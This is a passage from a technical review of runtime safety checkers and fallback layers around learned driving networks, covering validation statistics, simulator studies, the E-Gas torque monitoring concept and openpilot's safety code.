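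Werling and colleagues use a different estimate, (failures + 1)/(tests + 2). With no failures in 1,000 tests, it gives about 1 in 1,000, while the rule of three gives 3 in 1,000. This estimate is an average over all plausible failure rates, assuming every rate is equally likely before testing, and is not a 95% upper bound. For the partly blocked lane, their formula would require about 2 million successful trials of the complete system, while the rule of three requires 6 million.

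Testing with 3,000 challenges takes less time than 30 million hours of driving only if engineers create the challenges. A network that produces 10⁻⁴ dangerous outputs per hour would take 30 million hours to produce 3,000 of them. Engineers can inject wrong commands, use a simulator or stage scenes on a test track, but they have to show that these challenges resemble those the network would produce. Independence between challenges is just as important. If 3,000 video frames come from 30 separate encounters, the sample may be worth little more than 30 tests, which gives an upper bound of 10%.

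Werling and colleagues show how to make staged tests more representative. They measure real encounters with customer cars, fit a joint distribution to features such as speed, the obstacle's angle and how far it extends into the lane, and draw test cases from that distribution. They also warn against varying one condition at a time. In an example with artificial data, 100 such tests did not reveal that the obstacle's angle affected detection, but 96 tests that varied the conditions in combination did, because the angle mattered most together with speed.

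### Can such figures be justified on open roads?

Critics of numerical targets can reject the result even if they accept the arithmetic. A failure rate predicts future failures only if situations keep occurring as often as they did in the data, which they may not. Rare situations contribute much of the remaining risk, and some of them have not been identified. Werling and colleagues concede that they know of no method that can be said to find every hazardous scenario. The calculated total leaves out the risk from any scenario the engineers overlooked. On this view, engineers should rely on sound methods and explicit reasoning, as ISO 26262 does for software.

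The assumptions behind the numbers remain even when the numbers are left out. Werling and colleagues derive an implied limit of about 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D hardware from the tables in ISO 26262. This limit is the same for each hazard, however many hazards the car has. A hundred hazards at 10⁻⁸ would add up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the ASIL table would not show that total. ISO/PAS 8800 allows both approaches, with a section on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments in the safety case.

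The human baseline is also open to dispute. DGITM's *Accident data for safety validation* (2022), from the French transport ministry, uses the national accident database to derive reference accident rates for validating automated transport. In its comments on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) warns against relying on old or aggregated figures. For automated valet parking, for example, it considers decades-old national data on different types of vehicle a poor baseline. It asks for recent data from the area and service in question. Such data are more relevant, but a smaller area has fewer accidents, so the rate is less certain.

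Numerical targets are easier to defend as claims that road data can refute than as proof of safety. If the checker misses only 1 dangerous output in 1,000, the chance of two or more misses in the first 100 dangerous outputs on the road is about 0.5%, so two misses would be strong evidence against the claim. At 10⁻⁴ dangerous outputs per hour, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would produce 100 dangerous outputs in about 100 days. The manufacturer could then test the claim, provided that it can recognise the outputs that the checker missed.

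## What controlled experiments found

In a simulator, researchers can run a learned driver through the same scenes with and without a checker. If nothing else changes, any difference in the results is due to the checker. Such experiments between 2021 and 2026 found far fewer collisions with a checker. But the cars often drove more slowly or stopped permanently, and some fallbacks caused new crashes.

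### A fallback layer over a planner trained on 300 hours of driving

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, made an early comparison at Woven Planet, a Toyota company. Their neural network learned to plan by imitating 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. It does not receive camera images. A separate perception system supplies the positions of road users, the lanes and the traffic lights, and the network outputs a trajectory. A rule-based fallback layer then checks that trajectory in three ways:

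- **Physical limits.** Acceleration, jerk, curvature and the rate of steering must stay within bounds that the team measured on the real vehicle and usually tightened for comfort.
- **Traffic rules.** The car must not run a stop sign or a red light, take another vehicle's right of way or leave the road surface.
- **Collisions.** The trajectory must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users, and it must keep a minimum distance, time to collision and time gap.

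If the network's trajectory fails any check, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane. Some hold a speed, some keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some are emergency stops. The layer runs the same checks on each alternative and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the network's trajectory. A small violation can therefore lead to a small correction instead of a full stop.

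Vitelli and colleagues tested the planner on 80 hours of other recorded driving, cut into scenes of 25 seconds.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Harsh braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Falling behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A "collision" here means coming within 5 centimetres of a road user, an obstacle or the road edge. Harsh braking fell even though a checker usually acts by braking. The study counts harsh braking by jerk, and the layer rejects jerky trajectories, so it probably removed many abrupt manoeuvres that the network would have made. The layer also made the car drive more slowly. The last row counts the times when the car was at least 5 m/s slower than the human driver had been and behind the human's position.

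The safety layer kept collisions close to zero even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of data, which drove erratically without it. Many of the network's errors were simple, such as cutting corners or treating buses and other large vehicles as if they were the size of a car. The remaining collisions were of a different kind. The layer did not limit how close the car could drive to the edge of its lane. In one simulated case, the network had brought the car near the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not keep a comfortable distance. Each step had been within the limits, as with the slow drift in the running example.

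The team then let the system drive more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers ready to take over. The car merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked vehicles, and the fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The test showed that both layers work together on a real car in dense traffic, but it was too short to confirm the collision rate. By the rule of three, even 150 miles without a collision would only rule out rates above about 20 per 1,000 miles.

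### Fixed rules around newer networks

More recent tests use networks that drive from sensor data in the CARLA simulator. Two of these tests use Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 200 short routes with rare hazards, grouped into 100 pairs. The routes in each pair follow the same road and contain the same kind of hazard, but in one of them the objects look unfamiliar or are arranged in an unfamiliar way.

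In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) passed the commands from TransFuser v6, a strong published driving network, through a guard with five rules. One rule caps the steering angle in inverse proportion to the square of the speed, like the a/v² limit. The others restrict throttle or require braking for an obstacle on the planned path, a pedestrian, a red light or excess speed. The guard then sends the permitted command closest to the network's own.

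*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a larger system that includes a language model, but one of its tests isolates the fixed rules. The driving network SparseDriveV2 proposes trajectories, and a verifier scores them for collisions, road edges, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. If no trajectory passes, the car brakes.

Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, tested TransFuser++, an earlier network from the same family as v6, at junctions where a car or an ambulance runs a red light. They call their design "dual-process", after the psychological theory of fast intuition and slower reasoning. Written rules assign risk to places near road users, beyond lane markings the car must not cross, and in junctions where it must yield. If the risk anywhere along the network's path exceeds a fixed threshold, a conventional planner that can steer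 as well as brake takes over.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) presents a layer that adjusts a learned planner's output before the car carries it out.

| Study and test | Collisions, network alone | Collisions with the added layer | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, Fail2Drive | Pedestrians on 6.3% of routes, fixed objects on 15.0%, vehicles on 4.7% | 3.0%, 7.7% and 3.3% | Success on unfamiliar routes rose from 70.7% to 81.3% |
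| *AutoAgent0*, fixed rules only, Fail2Drive | 0.445 per route | 0.095 per route | Success fell from 63.4% to 60.0% |
| Janssen and colleagues, 160 junction scenarios | 48 with vehicles | 5 with vehicles, 7 with trees or fences | No figure |
| *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution*, 220 routes | 8.19 per km | 5.62 per km | Route completion rose by 15.8 points |

The rows use different units, so only their direction and rough size can be compared. About 5% of collisions remained in SafetyNet, 21% with the fixed rules of *AutoAgent0*, and between 50% and 70% in the three categories of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues. Under the error budget worked out earlier, the checker could let through only one dangerous output in 1,000. None of these layers comes near that figure, but their designers did not aim for it or build them to an ASIL.

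A fall in collisions can also mislead if it comes from cars standing still. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution* notes that stalled cars may never reach the place where a scenario's conflict occurs. Two of its results avoid this problem. Dividing the collision counts by the collision rates shows that cars with the layer drove about a fifth farther than those without it. In a smaller test on 36 routes, removing only the layer's check for overlapping vehicle outlines raised collisions from 10 to 17, while the distance driven changed by less than 0.2%.

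On the same benchmark, success fell with the fixed rules of *AutoAgent0* and rose with the guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues. When the *AutoAgent0* rules rejected a trajectory, the car could only brake, and a car that brakes behind a permanent obstacle never finishes. The other guard narrows its obstacle zone when the network is already steering around something, which lets the manoeuvre continue. The two studies used different networks, so this design difference may not explain the whole gap. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also ran only the guarded version themselves and took the unguarded network's scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so small changes in score may come from differences between the runs.

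Janssen and colleagues report that collisions with other vehicles fell by 89%. Including collisions with trees and fences, the total fell by 75%, from 48 to 12. TransFuser v6, which they ran without any checker, had 8 collisions, all with vehicles. In this scenario, using a better network reduced collisions slightly more than adding a checker to an older one.

The better network, TransFuser v6, still benefits from the checker. When Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested it, it failed 29% of the unfamiliar routes on its own and 19% with the checker. Networks improve fastest in situations that their training data cover, whereas a rule about stopping distance applies even to objects that appear in no training image.

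### After a rejection

The seven crashes into trees and fences show that after rejecting a dangerous path, the system also needs a replacement that the car can follow. In each case, the conventional planner steered away from the other vehicle, but its path required a sharper turn than the car could make at that moment, and the car drifted out of its lane and off the road. A fallback path needs the same check against physical limits as the network's output, and the check needs to account for how the steering actually responds.

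Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, organise fallbacks with an arbitration graph, a ranked tree of driving behaviours. Each behaviour proposes a trajectory, and a verifier tests the proposals in order of preference until one passes. A behaviour also has to supply a fail-safe trajectory for emergencies. The verifier rejects the proposal if the fail-safe trajectory would enter any area that another road user could reach under worst-case assumptions. In their automated driving example, the car goes through the options in this order:

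1. Carry out the preferred manoeuvre, such as a lane change, or the next best one, such as staying in lane.
2. Continue the last planned trajectory, which covers a brief failure to produce a new one.
3. Follow the stored fail-safe trajectory.
4. Make an emergency stop.

The verifier checks every action except the emergency stop, because the car must always have some command to carry out. Spieker and colleagues therefore require the stop to be simple and to work without knowledge of the surroundings. On a motorway at 120 km/h, however, this unchecked stop is the most drastic action available.

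The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator with two kinds of deliberate fault. In the first test, they made behaviours produce broken trajectories with high probability. The car still received stable commands, though the paper gives no failure counts. In the second, they loosened the conditions for a lane change so that the car would attempt it with a fast vehicle close behind in the next lane. Without the verifier, the car chose the lane change after 1.9 seconds and collided at 5.3 seconds. With the verifier, it stayed in its lane, slowed down and changed lanes after the other vehicle had passed. The second test used a single handmade scene, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail.

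*AutoAgent0* measured how the choice of fallback affects the result. All rows use the same driving network and an improved picture of the surroundings, which includes corrections by a language model:

| Action when no proposal passes | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| Random choice from a list of manoeuvres | 0.210 | 73.0% |
| Language model chooses and revises after each rejection | 0.145 | 83.4% |

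Moving past an obstacle completes more routes than waiting behind it, but it nearly tripled collisions in this test. The verifier had approved the manoeuvres beforehand based on the perceived scene and predictions of what other road users would do, both of which can be wrong.

In the same study, the researchers also tested the RSS distance rule around SparseDriveV2, but its braking request took effect only if the braking trajectory scored higher overall than the network's plan. In one scene with animals crossing the road, RSS requested braking, but the network's plan scored higher and the car hit the animals. The design that ISO 26262 favours does not weigh the checker's limit against progress.

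### Measuring false interventions

An intervention by the checker is false if the network's command would have been safe. On the road, nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. In a simulator, researchers can return to the moment it occurred, switch off the checker and let the network continue. If the car then keeps clear of everyone and obeys the traffic rules, the intervention was false. The false intervention rate is the number of false interventions per hour of ordinary driving.

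Vitelli and colleagues, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, and Janssen and colleagues do not report such a count, but some of their figures give an indirect measure. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues look at familiar routes, where the network already drives well and a guard that can only restrict commands can improve little. With the guard, success on these routes fell from 93.3% to 92.3%, about 3 runs in 300. On Bench2Drive, another benchmark with situations the network knows, it fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. These are net figures, so the three-run drop could mean that the guard spoiled three runs and rescued none, or that it spoiled thirteen and rescued ten.

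Slow driving is a more sensitive sign of the guard's effect. With the guard, the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of Fail2Drive routes, up from 72.3%, and the share of routes that ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The benchmark's driving score hardly changed on unfamiliar routes, because it penalises a stalled car and a collision in similar ways. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat these as different outcomes. Their argument is fair when the car stops behind a real hazard, but not when it stops on an empty motorway.

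A rough estimate suggests that preventing collisions and close calls accounts for only a small part of the 7.9% of road time that SafetyNet's fallback layer was in control. If the car averaged 10 miles per hour, the 150 miles took 15 hours, and the layer was in control for about 71 minutes. At the simulated rates, the network alone would have had about 14 collisions and 11 close calls over that distance. Preventing them would have taken about 4 minutes, assuming 10 seconds each. The rest of the time must have gone to traffic rules, comfort limits, longer recoveries and unnecessary interventions, in unknown proportions. The question of how many interventions were necessary also applies to *AutoAgent0*, where the version that could only brake triggered its fallback 54 times per kilometre in simulation.

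Scenes that need no intervention test for false alarms more directly, as in the experiments by Yang and Wang and by Bansal and colleagues described earlier. Yang and Wang found no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but at 95% confidence that result is consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per 100. At that rate, a car that meets 20 such situations an hour could brake falsely every 100 minutes.

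Engineers can reduce false interventions by making the checker slower to act, but then it misses more hazards. One alternative in *AutoAgent0* slows the car when the driving network's own scores show uncertainty, but only after three warnings in a row, which filters out brief fluctuations. In one scene, the warning did not last that long and the car hit a pedestrian. The filter did not prevent lost progress either, as the car successfully completed 46% of the test routes with this monitor and 64% with the network alone. With RSS, it completed 56% of the same routes, although RSS could act only when its plan also scored higher.

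### Reaction time on real hardware

In ISO 26262, the fault-tolerant time interval is the time from a fault to the hazardous event it would cause if nothing intervened. If a sideways drift of 1 metre is hazardous, the system must detect the fault, switch to the fallback and correct the drift within the roughly 0.8 seconds that the ISO 11270 steering limit allows.

A simulator can hide the fact that a checker is too slow, because the simulation can pause while the checker runs. Janssen and colleagues' system ran slower than real time. It also examined only 12.5 metres of path. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s, its planner's maximum speed, needs 14 metres to stop, even without any delay.

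*AutoAgent0* paused the simulation while the language model chose a recovery manoeuvre. In separate timing tests, the default model took a median of 4.7 seconds per request, in which a car at 120 km/h travels more than 150 metres. The paper states that its safety gains do not demonstrate protection during such a delay. Checking one trajectory against the fixed rules took a median of 12 milliseconds and less than about 31 milliseconds in 95% of cases. The driving network needed a median of 0.4 seconds to plan and more than 1.3 seconds in the slowest 5% of cases, so the checker also has to handle late commands.

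In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues measured timing on physical machines. They ran the network and the safety software on one chip under a hypervisor, a software layer that divides processors, memory and devices between separate operating systems. The "rich" domain runs Linux and the neural network. The "safe" domain reads the sensors needed for safety, runs the monitor and a simple controller, and is the only domain with access to the motors. The network can send its command only through a shared buffer, and the safe domain controls whether the command is used.

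Their first machine was a pole balancing upright on a rotating arm. The monitor combines the angles and speeds of the arm and pole, written as a vector *x*, into a single number:

instability = xᵀPx,

where *P* is a matrix calculated in advance. Below 1, the simple controller can still bring the pole back upright. When the value reaches 1, the monitor switches to that controller, and it returns control to the network only below 0.1, so that the two do not alternate rapidly. It also switches if no new command arrives in time. When the researchers disturbed the pole with a strong push, the network drove it towards instability and the simple controller recovered it.

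The system had to produce a command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip through the network took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving a margin of 24 microseconds. Calculating the instability value took less than half a microsecond. A strict guarantee would require the monitor to test the predicted next state, since one bad command could push the pole beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues omitted this test because computing time was limited and the estimated recoverable region was conservative, and they saw no such failure in their experiments.

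Their other machine was a small rover in a corridor about 2 metres wide. The safe domain measured distances with lidar ten times a second. As the rover approached an obstacle, it capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person released it. Three tests challenged this arrangement:

- The network's output was fixed close to the top speed of 3 m/s with a wall or obstacle ahead, and the rover stopped in time.
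- Someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the stop command followed within one 100-millisecond cycle.
- In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands. The speed caps took effect near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

The researchers kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in the narrow corridor. At 3 m/s, the rover covers 30 centimetres in one cycle, less than a tenth of what the car in the running example covers. The safe domain on the rover also ran a reduced version of Linux, not the real-time operating system used for the pole. The tests therefore demonstrate the separation and give useful timings, but they do not compare crash rates with and without the monitor or show compliance with ISO 26262.

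A human fallback takes much longer to react. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested openpilot in simulation with false distances and false road curvature, which a printed pattern on a vehicle or the road might cause. They added fixed acceleration limits, automatic emergency braking and a model of a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. Emergency braking worked best when it used sensors independent of the affected camera. Steering errors were harder to counter, partly because a car accelerating sideways at the ISO 11270 limit drifts more than 9 metres in 2.5 seconds. Very alert drivers prevented clearly more of these errors.

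### A battery estimator assessed against two standards

The driving studies tested their checkers but did not assess them against a safety standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, made such an assessment for a learned function that does not drive, a neural network that estimates how much charge a battery holds from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

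A conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent thermal runaway, a self-accelerating overheating of the battery. The RISE researchers went through the typical sensor faults in ISO 26262 and assigned each safety measure to the monitor or to the network. Several concerns remained with the network and therefore fell under the process in ISO/PAS 8800:

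- detecting, during use, an estimate that is stuck at a plausible value or that oscillates;
- detecting, with known test patterns, an estimate that is stuck or has a constant offset;
- responding correctly when a sensor value is out of range.

The monitor cannot catch every fault. If the charge estimate sticks at 60%, for example, the value is plausible, and voltage and temperature may look normal until the battery is nearly full.

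The researchers then injected faults into the network's inputs. Each input is stored as 64 bits, and in each test they fixed one bit at 0 or 1 for an entire battery discharge. They tested both values for 62 bits of each of the three inputs, a total of 372 combinations. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature, and only faults in the high-order bits had much effect.

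Some faults stayed hidden for a long time. With bit 11 of the voltage fixed at 1, the estimate was correct until the charge fell below about 44%, so a test with a well-charged battery would have missed the fault. The network receives inputs scaled to between 0 and 1. When a value of 0.5 or more is stored, this bit is already 1, so the fault changes nothing. Just below 0.5 the bit should be 0, and fixing it at 1 multiplies the value by four.

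The size of an input error did not predict the size of the output error. Bits fixed at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the temperature errors had the smallest effect on the estimate. The researchers suggest that this is due to how the network weights its inputs.

They conclude that the monitor needs to detect such input faults, but they left testing the monitor to future work. The monitor and the network both use voltage, the input with the largest effect on the estimate. A faulty voltage sensor can therefore be a common cause of errors in both unless the monitor has a separate measurement.

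### What a simulated test leaves out

Simulated road users do not behave like real ones. In the SafetyNet tests, other vehicles kept to their recorded paths and could avoid a collision only by changing speed, and following drivers reacted to sudden braking. The collision count is therefore a poor measure of the risk that a lorry hits the car from behind after a false intervention.

Perception is often better in the test than on the road. The SafetyNet scenes consist of recorded perception output, so a pedestrian whom the sensors missed is also absent from the simulation and cannot be hit. The checker of Janssen and colleagues combined the network's own object detections with exact data from the simulator, including vehicle speeds, lanes, the map and which vehicle was an ambulance. In *AutoAgent0*, success rose from 83.4% to 90.3% and collisions fell from 0.145 to 0.110 per route when the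 full system received the true scene instead of the perceived one. Perfect perception thus eliminated about 40% of the failed routes.

The guard from Patiño Idarraga and colleagues worked without such exact data. It uses the driving network's own detections, so one error can make both fail, but it also has a radar channel that reacts to any solid object on the planned path. In one test, the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, but the radar detected the wall, so the guard stopped the car.

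The scenarios also favour the checker when the same people write its rules and the tests. Janssen and colleagues included a rule about giving way to emergency vehicles and then tested with an ambulance. Their 160 scenarios are variations on one event, combining four junctions, five speeds, four trigger distances and two vehicle types. They set the intervention threshold by experiment and do not describe separate scenarios for tuning and testing. A benchmark built by others, such as Fail2Drive, reduces this problem, though developers can still adapt their rules to it over time.

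Even a fair set of test hazards does not show how often those hazards occur on real roads. Fail2Drive routes average 219 metres and are built around rare hazards, whereas a car on a motorway may drive for weeks without meeting one, so the results cannot be converted into failures per hour without data on real traffic. The SafetyNet scenes come from ordinary city driving, so a rough conversion is possible. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is about one every 11 hours, while the illustrative budget in the previous section allowed one hazardous event in 10 million hours. The two rates are for different kinds of event, and many of the simulated collisions may have been light contact with a road edge, but these differences do not account for a gap of about a millionfold. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned planners, distinguishes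 safety on a benchmark from assurance in operation and finds that public evidence is still mostly of the first kind.

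## Designs in vehicles on the road

Production cars contain checkers too, but outsiders can examine few of them closely. Engine controllers have used checkers to limit torque since the 1990s, and the safety code of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, is public. NVIDIA and Waymo describe their checkers only in general terms. Tesla argues that some fixed limits prevent a machine-learned driver from acting safely.

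### Torque limits in engine control

Drive-by-wire replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with software, so a software error could make the car accelerate by itself. German carmakers guard against this with a three-level monitoring concept called E-Gas. Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016), in *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*, date its use to the 1990s. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's blog series, Audi, BMW, Porsche, VW and Daimler compared their engine controllers, found the monitoring almost identical, and agreed to standardise it.

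A chip safety manual from Texas Instruments (2023) outlines the three levels, which are unrelated to the SAE levels of automation. In an engine controller, they work as follows:

- Level 1 reads the accelerator pedal and computes the torque.
- Level 2 checks level 1 using a small set of inputs. It calculates the highest torque that the pedal position can justify and intervenes if the engine produces more.
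- Level 3 checks the processor. An external monitoring element tests whether the processor still carries out the other two levels correctly.

If the driver presses the pedal lightly, level 2 might permit 80 newton metres (Nm) of torque. If a fault in level 1 then produces 250 Nm, level 2 cuts the torque, whatever caused the fault. Level 1 corresponds to the learned driver and level 2 to the checker. Level 3 is needed because levels 1 and 2 usually share a processor, and a defective processor could corrupt both the torque and the check.

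*E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) assigns ASIL B to the safety goal of preventing unintended acceleration and QM to that of preventing a loss of acceleration. The class numbers from ISO 26262 can explain the difference. A car that surges forward in everyday traffic can kill a pedestrian, which gives S3 and E4. C1 is plausible because the driver can still brake, and a car's brakes are stronger than its engine. These numbers add up to 8, which means ASIL B. If the engine stops pulling, the car coasts with working brakes and steering. Engineers can argue that drivers control this in general, which is class C0 and leads to QM.

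An engine checker has a safe response, because it can reduce the torque whenever the correct torque is uncertain. A steering checker has no equivalent, since too little steering in a bend can be as dangerous as too much on a straight road. E-Gas rates unintended deceleration QM, but a combustion engine slows a car only gently, while a network with access to the brakes could stop the car hard in front of a lorry. The type of drive also affects the rating, and engineers rate some electric cars with separate motors for individual wheels at ASIL D.

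Level 2 also needs a tolerance, because its simplified calculation never matches the real torque exactly. Jones, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Unintended Acceleration and Deceleration Hazards*, set one for electric trucks. They use simulations to find the smallest torque error that makes a truck accelerate or slow dangerously, and express the permitted error as a formula. They then insert faults into real trucks and measure the resulting acceleration. Their simplified torque calculation also reduces the number of input signals that engineers must treat as safety-related.

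The E-Gas monitoring concept is still in use. *Research on Torque Management Safety Monitoring Control for Hybrid Vehicles* (2025) applies a limit on allowable torque to hybrid cars, and AUTOSAR's *Technical Safety Concept Status Report* has a chapter on platform features for E-Gas monitoring. The concept is public, but carmakers keep the software and torque limits for their cars private.

Level 2 of E-Gas uses the pedal position, which reflects what the driver wants, as a reference for the correct torque. A checker for a network that steers has no comparable signal for the correct steering angle, so it can only apply general physical limits or compute its own model of the road.

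### The safety code of openpilot

Openpilot is made by comma.ai, which reported about 20,000 users in 2025. Its main device runs the neural network and connects to cars that already have adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance. A separate microcontroller called the panda sits between the device and the car's internal data network. Its safety code, written in C, blocks any command that breaks a limit. In 2018, comma.ai classified everything on the main device as QM, including the software that determines the car's path.

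The learned driving function has changed greatly since then. In *openpilot 0.10*, released in August 2025, comma.ai removed the hand-written optimiser that had turned the network's prediction into a drivable trajectory. This change applies to steering and, in an optional "Experimental" mode, to speed. For *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai trained the driving network entirely inside a simulator that is itself a neural network. The panda's limits do not depend on how the network is trained, so comma.ai could make both changes without having to justify the limits again. The driving software also learns each car's steering delay during use, but this does not alter the limits.

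According to the documentation of *opendbc*, the project that now contains the safety code, the panda sends nothing to the car until the software selects a safety mode for that car model. A variable called "controls_allowed" then determines whether the panda lets commands through. Switching on cruise control allows them, and pressing the brake pedal blocks them.

Comma.ai published rules for the limits in 2018. Later code and documentation keep most of them:

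| Rule in 2018 | Later code and documentation |
|---|---|
| Acceleration stays between −3.5 and 2 m/s² | The safety tests for Ford cars use the same values |
| After a completely wrong steering command, the driver has at least 1 second before the car deviates significantly | The ISO 11270 limits apply, under which a drift of 1 metre takes 0.9 seconds |
| The driver needs less than 3 Nm of extra torque to override the steering | The Toyota control code caps the command at 1,500 units on the steering system's own scale |
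| Either pedal or the cancel button stops all commands | The brake pedal and cancel button still do; users may keep the steering active while pressing the accelerator, but openpilot then cannot control the speed |

The steering rule has become slightly looser. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.8 metres on each side, so it crosses the line before it drifts 1 metre. The 3 Nm rule is the hardest to verify from the code, because someone has to measure how much torque 1,500 units produce in each model.

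The Ford tests, which date from before comma.ai moved the safety code into opendbc, show why a fixed number can be a poor limit. They cap curvature at 0.02 per metre, a bend with a radius of 50 metres. At 120 km/h, that bend would require a sideways acceleration of 22 m/s², far more than the tyres can deliver. The useful limit at that speed is on the change in curvature, at 0.0001 per metre for each command. If the car receives 20 commands a second, the sideways acceleration can grow by about 2.2 m/s² every second, and the car would take about 1.4 seconds to drift 1 metre. This satisfies the one-second rule, but the acceleration can keep growing afterwards.

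Comma.ai changed the method in June 2025, when *openpilot 0.9.9* introduced one limit on sideways acceleration and another on jerk, both valid at all speeds. This is the a/v² rule with a limit on how quickly the command may change. The new code first covered Tesla cars, and comma.ai announced that Ford, Nissan and one Toyota model would follow.

Such a limit requires an accurate speed measurement, so the Ford code compares two speed signals and blocks commands if they differ by more than 2 m/s. At 120 km/h, an error of that size would allow sideways acceleration about 13% above the limit. The tests also corrupt messages to confirm that the panda rejects them, but they exempt the second speed signal, whose checksum the code does not verify.

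At openpilot's braking limit of 3.5 m/s², a car needs about 159 metres to stop from 120 km/h, so in an emergency the driver or the car's own automatic emergency braking system has to brake harder. One Ford test confirms that openpilot cannot send the signal that would disable that system.

### Testing the limits in public

The code for these limits is short enough to test thoroughly. According to *opendbc*, automatic tools check it against MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for safer C programs, and unit tests cover each supported car variant. The tests must execute every line of the safety code. At ASIL D, Part 6 highly recommends a stricter measure, in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

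Comma.ai also checks its tests with mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate errors in the code, such as turning "less than" into "greater than", and checks that at least one test fails. In *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai reports cutting this process from 45 minutes to 30 seconds with its own tool. The company also shortened the safety tests by 31% by trying values only around each threshold, which works because the checks are threshold comparisons.

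Outsiders can also follow how a change enters the code. In *Toyota*, the contributor chrispypatt (2024) proposed code that lets openpilot control the speed of certain Toyotas. These cars have two acceleration messages, and the safety code must allow real values in only one of them. The mutation tests failed at one stage, and a reviewer asked for a different test design. The change entered the code in September 2025, nearly a year after it was proposed. The reviewer had wanted comma.ai to approve the safety part, but a comma.ai developer waived that approval because the function required a debug setting.

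That decision may have been reasonable for experimental code, but it shows the difference between open review and the formal process of ISO 26262. At ASIL D, the standard requires assessors who are independent of the department that develops the software. In *Safety*, comma.ai states that it follows ISO 26262 guidelines and has carried out a hazard analysis, but the company's own account is weaker evidence than an independent assessment or a certificate. It offers openpilot without any warranty of fitness.

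Comma.ai has acknowledged that the panda is not an ASIL D microcontroller. Much of the protection comes from the car's power steering, which carmakers develop to ASIL D because its motor can overpower the driver. Openpilot sends only the messages that the steering system accepts from driver assistance functions, and the steering system limits the torque they can request according to speed.

Comma.ai warns other developers not to bypass the steering system's torque limit by sending a signal that the car is parking when it is moving fast. Parking mode permits much higher torque, and comma.ai argues that external safety code can't make this mode safe at motorway speed because the available angle sensor was not designed for that purpose. After testing the method in a Prius on a closed airstrip, the company called it extremely dangerous. The safety argument for openpilot therefore depends partly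 on the carmaker's unpublished steering software.

### When doing nothing is safe

In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai argues that doing nothing is always a safe option in a Level 2 system, because the driver still has the steering wheel and pedals if the panda blocks every command. It concludes that functional safety does not depend on the neural network, and that users may modify the network as long as they do not change the panda code or the driver monitoring.

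The argument holds only if the driver reacts quickly. If the steering torque disappears at 120 km/h in a bend with a radius of 740 metres and the car continues straight, it drifts 1 metre in about 1.2 seconds. With a radius of 500 metres, it takes 0.95 seconds. The 2018 rules also covered this case and required that the driver have at least one second to react.

Switching off the driving function is no longer safe without an attentive driver. Much (2015) estimated in *The Safe State* that a Level 3 car has to keep driving for about 7 to 15 seconds until the driver is ready to take over. At 120 km/h, the car covers between 230 and 500 metres in that time. For higher levels of automation, Much estimated several minutes. The fallback has to steer and brake throughout this period.

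Even at Level 2, openpilot's safety argument rests partly on a neural network. Its driver monitoring uses a camera and a learned model to detect distraction, and it runs on the main device, outside the panda's C code. In 2026, comma.ai released a version that recognises phone use better. It trained the model on labels from a large vision-language model and checked the method against about 1,000 human-labelled images. The panda can limit a wrong steering command without any network, but keeping the driver watching when the limited command takes effect depends partly on a network that the panda does not check.

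### Two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA announced in early 2026 that its DRIVE AV software would debut in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA and reach US roads by the end of the year. An end-to-end network does most of the driving. A "parallel classical safety stack", as NVIDIA calls it, runs alongside the network to add redundancy and keep the car within defined safety parameters. DRIVE AV is a Level 2 system in this car, including in city traffic.

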